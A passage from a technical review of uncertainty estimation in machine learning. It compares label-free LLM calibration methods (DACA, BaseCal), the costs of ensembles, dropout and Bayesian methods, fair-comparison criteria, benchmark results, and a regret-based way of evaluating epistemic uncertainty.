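Large language models offer another source of calibration. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Post-training tends to make models overconfident, while base models are often fairly well calibrated. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model in place of labels. Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), works on multiple-choice questions:

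1. Collect unlabelled questions from the subject in which the model will be used.
2. Record the probabilities that the base model and the post-trained model give to each option.
3. Discard every question on which their top choices differ.
4. On the remaining questions, choose the τ that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.
5. Divide the post-trained model's scores by τ on all future questions.

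If p_i is the base model's probability for option i and z lists the post-trained model's scores, step 4 minimises the average of

Σ_i p_i · ln( p_i / softmax_i(z/τ) )

Without step 3, the method makes the model underconfident. Suppose a question has two options, and the post-trained model gives A a probability of 0.98 while the base model gives it 0.3. No temperature can lower the post-trained model's probability for A below 0.5, so an infinite τ gives the closest match. A few such questions can make τ far too high. The base model's 0.3 is also weak evidence about whether A is right, because the post-trained model is usually more accurate.

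Luo and colleagues state that the best τ is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less than an equal share of the probability. This is true for two options but not always for more. For example, if the post-trained scores are 5, 4 and −5 and the base probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the best τ is about 7.3. That is still high enough to cause underconfidence, so the reason for step 3 still holds.

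They fitted a separate τ for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The table gives the average ECE. The second method, which also needs no labels, averages the model's answers over different orders of the options.

| Model | Unadjusted | Option orders | DACA | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.115 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 0.237 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
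| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 0.162 | 0.103 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.129 | 0.093 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA reduced the ECE by 39% to 64% and beat labelled temperature scaling for three of the four models. The comparison favoured DACA because the labelled validation sets for each subject were small. With plenty of labels from the right subject, labelled temperature scaling should do at least as well.

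The base model doesn't have to be the one the post-trained model came from. On medical exam questions, using Gemma-3-12B's base model reduced the ECE of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, from 0.212 to 0.070. Using Llama-3-8B, whose own calibration was worse, reduced it to 0.080.

DACA doesn't need labels, but it assumes that the base model is calibrated on the new questions, and checking that would require labels. It also fits τ only to questions on which the models agree. These are probably easier, so the post-trained model may remain overconfident on the rest.

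*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to free-form answers. The post-trained model generates an answer, and the base model is then run on it. The confidence is the average probability that the base model assigns to each word or word fragment in the answer. Unlike a single temperature, this adjusts the confidence of each answer separately and can change how answers rank by confidence. Another version needs less computation because it learns a linear map from the post-trained model's final features to the base model's, which avoids running the base model on each new answer.

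Both papers report that adjusted models are more accurate on answers whose confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. This doesn't show that the adjustment ranks answers better, because lowering an overconfident model's confidence can raise this accuracy without changing the order. Fewer answers then exceed the threshold, and they are the ones to which the model originally gave the highest confidence.

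On MMLU, Tan and colleagues obtained a lower ECE than DACA for all three models they tested, for example 0.039 against 0.070 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their results on free-form questions varied more. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the version that runs the base model.

| Questions | Unadjusted | BaseCal | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
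| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.091 |

On TriviaQA, the base model was almost as useful as labels. On Natural Questions, BaseCal cut ECE by nearly half, but it was still five times that of labelled scaling. The labels, however, came from the same dataset as the test questions. When Tan and colleagues fitted the temperature on one dataset and used it on another, the ECE of labelled scaling rose by an average of 0.089, while that of the BaseCal version that needs less computation hardly changed.

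## Calibration and cost compared on equal terms

Most results so far come from papers that propose a method, and each paper uses its own networks, data and amount of computation. A method that uses unlabelled inputs often also has more computation, a better starting point or more labels for tuning, and any of these could explain its advantage.

### What each method costs

In the table, W is the number of weights in one network, M is the number of ensemble members, and T is the number of dropout passes or weight samples. A pass is one run of the full network on one input.

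| Method | Trainings | Passes per prediction | Stored weights | Data beyond the labelled training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | W | Labelled validation examples |
| Deep ensemble | M | M | M × W | None |
| Ensemble of adapters | M short ones on a pretrained model | M | W plus M small corrections | None after pretraining |
| MC dropout | 1 | T | W | None |
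| Last-layer Laplace | 1 | 1 | W plus one number per pair of features | None |
| SNGP or DDU | 1 | 1 | W plus one or more covariance matrices | None |
| Transductive dropout | 1, of two networks together | T, plus one of the rate network | W plus the rate network | Unlabelled target inputs |
| Function-space variational inference | 1 | T | 2W | Context points |
| Function-space empirical Bayes | 1 | 1 | W | Context points |
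| MOD or *Agree to Disagree* | M | M | M × W | Unlabelled or synthetic inputs |
| Regularised disagreement | 1, then M short ones | M | M × W | Unlabelled inputs that include the new class |
| Nu-ensemble | M, with longer epochs | M | M × W | Unlabelled source inputs |
| Self-supervised BNN | 1 pretraining, then the last layer | 1 | W plus one number per pair of features | Unlabelled inputs |
| Weighted temperature scaling | 1, plus a discriminator | 1 | W | Labelled validation examples and unlabelled target inputs |

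Gillis and Trappenberg describe Masksembles, a method between MC dropout and deep ensembles. It replaces dropout's random masks with a few fixed ones, and the user can make it behave more like either method by adjusting how much the masks overlap.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled images and wants an ensemble of ten networks. Random labelling adds the 5,000 unlabelled images to every network's training set, which makes each epoch (one pass through the training data) six times as long. Self-supervised pretraining can use all 6,000 images without labels and needs two altered copies of each.

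| Method | Images processed per epoch | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, ten members | 10,000 | 10 |
| MC dropout, ten passes | 1,000 | 10 |
| Nu-ensemble, ten members | 60,000 | 10 |
| Pretrained encoder with a Bayesian last layer | 12,000 | 1 |

Whether the ensemble or the pretrained encoder uses less computation depends on how long pretraining lasts and how many predictions the hospital makes. If the ensemble trains for 100 epochs and the encoder for 1,000, the ensemble processes 6 million images and the encoder 12 million. Training on an image takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes, so training the encoder takes about 18 million more passes. But the encoder saves nine passes on every prediction, so it uses less computation overall after about 2 million patches. If a suitable pretrained encoder is already available, it uses less from the start.

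With a frozen encoder, each image goes through the large network once, and only the small prediction head runs repeatedly. In their 2024 active-learning paper, Bickford Smith and colleagues scored each candidate with 100 samples of the head's parameters. Their CIFAR-10 encoder took 75 milliseconds for 256 images, or about 15 seconds for 50,000. Running a network of that speed 100 times on each image would take 24 minutes. Their longest run, on CIFAR-10 without a pretrained encoder, took 200 hours. At 29 seconds per label, the pretrained version should need just over two hours. Pretraining saved much less time with simple networks, only halving the time per label on MNIST, from 32 seconds to 17.

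### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To show that unlabelled inputs improve uncertainty estimates, a comparison should give every method:

- the same pretraining;
- the same labelled validation data;
- the same budget for tuning settings;
- the same computation, in training and in prediction;
- some test inputs unlike the unlabelled ones.

The last condition matters because a network can learn to be uncertain about one collection of images. A hospital that wants to use a classifier only on its own slides can relax this condition and test on a separate sample of those slides. But the result would not show how the classifier behaves when the hospital changes its stain again.

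None of the most striking results for methods that use unlabelled inputs meets all five conditions.

| Comparison | Where it falls short |
|---|---|
| Self-supervised BNN against a deep ensemble | Pretraining: the ensemble's members started from scratch |
| Active learning with and without a pretrained encoder | Pretraining: the supervised networks matched the others only in size |
| Nu-ensemble against an ordinary ensemble | Computation: epochs six times as long. Validation data: 5,000 labels, used partly to choose a setting that an ordinary ensemble lacks |
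| Transductive dropout against MC dropout | Test inputs: the unlabelled patients came from the same British population. Network design: more than half of the gain came from letting the dropout rate depend on the input |
| Regularised disagreement against an ordinary ensemble | Test inputs: the unlabelled images already included the new classes |
| Function-space empirical Bayes on FashionMNIST | Test inputs: possibly the same collection as the context points |

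The failure for regularised disagreement follows from its purpose, which is to find new classes in a collection the hospital already has. The missing pretraining is more serious, because a pretrained ensemble might have done just as well.

Comparisons on pretrained models have other problems. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) gives MC dropout 20 passes but its deep ensemble only three members, which differ in the order of their training data. *UAT-LITE* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, using the same pretrained language model, fine-tuning recipe and evaluation code for all its baselines unless stated otherwise. It compares five dropout passes with five fine-tuned models, so both need similar computation per prediction, though the ensemble needs five times the fine-tuning. It excludes Laplace approximations because they need extra fitting. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty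 Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) excludes deep ensembles because the computation they need grows with the number of members. That is reasonable for users with a fixed compute budget, but beating the remaining baselines doesn't show that a method would beat deep ensembles, the strongest standard method.

### Tests on a common footing

In a 2019 benchmark, Ovadia and colleagues found that deep ensembles generally held up best on distorted test images, ahead of MC dropout and temperature scaling. In a 2021 benchmark, Sagawa and colleagues found that methods using unlabelled inputs had limited success on realistic shifts, such as testing on data from a different hospital, but they scored only the quality of the predictions, not their calibration. Both benchmarks used much smaller networks than the pretrained models now in use.

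*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library, includes a newer test with a vision transformer. Its developers pretrained the network on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of photographs, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet. They repeated both steps three times with different seeds, so the ensemble's members do not share a pretrained starting point, which is rare because pretraining takes so much computation. The ensemble classified 82.19% of images correctly, compared with 80.67% for one network, and had the lowest NLL, at 0.65. Tripling the computation removed about 8% of the errors. After temperature scaling, the ensemble could answer for 67.9% of images with a 5% error rate, passing the rest to a person. The paper gives the ensemble's calibration error after scaling as 0.01%, but this is probably meant to be 0.01, since sampling noise alone would exceed 0.01% on a test set of ImageNet's size.

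Most ensembles of large models instead start from one set of pretrained weights. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) compares methods on DINO image encoders. MC dropout was often less accurate than a single ordinary network and at best slightly better calibrated. Deep ensembles consistently raised accuracy and were well calibrated on most datasets, but poorly calibrated on Oxford Pets, a collection of cat and dog breeds. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of low-rank adapters was more accurate and better calibrated than the full ensemble. The paper's claims for its own proposed method deserve some caution, but there is less reason to suspect bias in its comparison of the other methods. These results suggest that the compute saved by using MC dropout on pretrained transformers does not make up for its weaker performance, and that adapters can provide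 much of an ensemble's benefit.

In *probly*'s broader benchmark, which used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the value of an ensemble depended on the task. A single ordinary network was highly competitive when the model could decline to answer on uncertain inputs, but deep ensembles and several other methods were clearly better at detecting unfamiliar images. Evidential networks, which output a distribution over lists of class probabilities in one pass, did badly on both tasks.

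The results were different for active learning. On two tabular datasets, no method beat an ordinary network given labels for the examples where its top two classes were closest in probability. Most didn't even beat an ordinary network given labels for randomly chosen examples. On CIFAR-10, ensembles did beat the ordinary network, but mainly because they were better classifiers. Even with randomly chosen examples, they matched the ordinary network with examples chosen by probability gap.

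These tests compare the standard methods only with one another. The second hospital needs a comparison between a deep ensemble and the methods that train on unlabelled inputs, with all of them starting from the same pretrained model.

### Four methods on handwritten digits

Bickford Smith and colleagues also tested whether the standard methods separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They trained a small convolutional network on either 10 or 10,000 labelled MNIST digits and estimated its uncertainty in four ways:

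- a deep ensemble of ten networks;
- a Laplace approximation over the weights, treating them as independent;
- MC dropout with a rate of 0.5;
- mean-field variational inference, which learns an independent Gaussian for every weight.

Every method except the ensemble used 1,000 weight samples. Handwritten digits are rarely ambiguous, so with enough labels a network should classify nearly all of them correctly and confidently. Almost all of the uncertainty after ten labels is therefore epistemic, and a good method should identify it as such.

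None of the four methods gave a stable estimate of aleatoric (irreducible) uncertainty. Total uncertainty was high on many test digits after ten labels and much lower after 10,000, so most of it was reducible. But the ensemble, MC dropout and variational inference all classed much of it as aleatoric at first, and their aleatoric estimates then shrank as labels were added. The Laplace approximation's aleatoric estimate grew on many digits after more training, although the digits had not changed.

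Suppose, for example, that each of ten networks gives a different digit a probability of 0.5 and splits the rest evenly over the other nine. Their average gives every digit 0.1, with an entropy of 2.30 nats. Each network's own entropy is 1.79 nats, so the mutual information is only 0.51 nats. The formula attributes 78% of the uncertainty to the image, although all of it comes from having only ten training examples.

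The test shows inconsistency, but it doesn't rank the methods or measure their calibration. It used one easy dataset and one small network, with 1,000 labelled images for validation but only ten for training. The results might also change with a different prior or a last-layer Laplace approximation.

### The dispute over evaluation

This check was possible on MNIST only because its labels are nearly free of noise. On most real data, researchers have to rely on indirect tests, mostly OOD detection and active learning.

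Paplhám and colleagues argue that both tests reward something else. If one knew the densities, the ideal score for OOD detection would be

density of x among the unfamiliar inputs / density of x among the source inputs

This ratio doesn't involve labels, and it stays the same however many labelled examples the model learns from, whereas epistemic uncertainty should shrink as that number grows. In active learning, the best input to label next is the one whose label would most reduce the retrained model's error over all inputs, which may not be the input on which the model is most wrong.

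Their alternative is to measure regret, the model's expected loss on an input minus the lowest expected loss anyone could achieve there. If p(y) is the true probability of label y and q(y) is the model's, then with NLL as the loss

regret = Σ_y p(y) ln[ p(y) / q(y) ]

Suppose 80% of pathologists would call a patch a tumour and the network assigns that label a probability of 0.6. The best possible forecast, 0.8, has an expected NLL of 0.50 nats. The network's is 0.59, so its regret, the difference, is 0.09. Regret is a natural target for mutual information because, for an exact Bayesian model, mutual information equals the expected regret under the model's posterior.

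To estimate p, Paplhám and colleagues used datasets in which several people labelled each image, including CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They discarded inputs in order, starting with those each method rated most uncertain, and measured the average regret on the rest. The normalised score is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. The table compares some of their fourteen methods, none of which trains on unlabelled inputs. Lower is better in the last two columns. SWAG samples weights from a distribution fitted to snapshots taken late in training.

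| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 images | Active learning, average accuracy | Regret, normalised | Regret, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, five networks | 95.9% | 0.902 | 83.1% | 0.478 | 0.136 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.1 | 94.9% | 0.834 | 78.6% | 0.540 | 0.197 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.5 | 93.4% | 0.837 | 77.7% | 0.557 | 0.228 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 94.8% | 0.872 | 77.5% | 0.476 | 0.191 |
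| SNGP | 94.6% | 0.816 | 73.1% | 0.370 | 0.122 |
| DDU | 95.2% | 0.899 | 67.3% | 0.438 | 0.156 |
| SWAG | 90.0% | 0.822 | 79.8% | 0.246 | 0.112 |
| Evidential network | 90.3% | 0.861 | 80.7% | 0.153 | 0.814 |

The ensemble ranked first of the fourteen methods on both indirect tests but eighth on normalised regret. Across all fourteen, the ranking by regret had a correlation of 0.18 with the rankings by active learning and by detection of CIFAR-100 images, and 0.04 with the ranking by detection of less similar images. With so few methods, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.28, so none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. Noise in the regret ranking alone doesn't explain the weak correlations, since the regret rankings from two training seeds had a correlation of 0.93 with each other.

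### What regret does and does not settle

The normalised score should be read together with average regret. The evidential network was the best at ordering its own errors, but its average regret was by far the highest of the fourteen, and a clinic would rather have a model with less regret. Both regret and the ranking also depend on the choice of loss. When the Brier score replaced NLL, the evidential network fell from first to thirteenth.

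Regardless of these choices, the deep ensemble beat both versions of MC dropout on CIFAR-10 in accuracy, OOD detection, active learning, and regret under every loss the benchmark used. The evidence from the smaller datasets is less clear because the benchmark used different optimisers for the ensembles and the dropout networks.

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2023) conclude that no current method adequately separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in classification, partly because the two estimates tend to rank inputs in nearly the same order. They therefore consider it infeasible to act differently on each kind, for example by repeating a recording when uncertainty is aleatoric and asking a clinician when it is epistemic. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison of four methods in which deep ensembles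 separated the two best, though even the best of the four may be inadequate.

Paplhám and colleagues object that similar rankings don't show the two estimates to be inaccurate. On CIFAR-10H, the true noise and the true regret have a correlation of 0.87, because networks make most of their errors on images that people also find ambiguous, so accurate estimates of the two would also be similar. In their own results, however, the aleatoric estimate ordered inputs by regret better than the epistemic estimate did for thirteen of the fourteen methods. On the two datasets where noise and regret differed clearly and the rankings were stable enough to use, the best combination of a method's two estimates was typically only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than its better single estimate. De Jong and colleagues' practical conclusion therefore still holds for now, even if one of their reasons for it is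 weak.

Regret has limits as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. It includes errors caused by inadequate model design or training, which more labels would not remove. However, it also includes mistakes that ensemble members share, which disagreement between them does not reveal. In networks trained on randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, average regret fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000. The annotators' votes are also an imperfect substitute for the truth. Fifty people may disagree about an image because it is only 32 by 32 pixels, while the network learned from a single definite label per image.

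Paplhám and colleagues recommend choosing a test that suits the decision the estimate will support. Even true regret, which no real method could know, was generally a worse guide to which images to label than the entropy of the network's prediction. The pathologist who wants to catch the classifier's mistakes needs a ranking by total uncertainty, because an ambiguous patch deserves a second look as much as an unfamiliar one. The hospital can test that ranking with one label per patch, but to measure regret it would need several pathologists to label every test patch.
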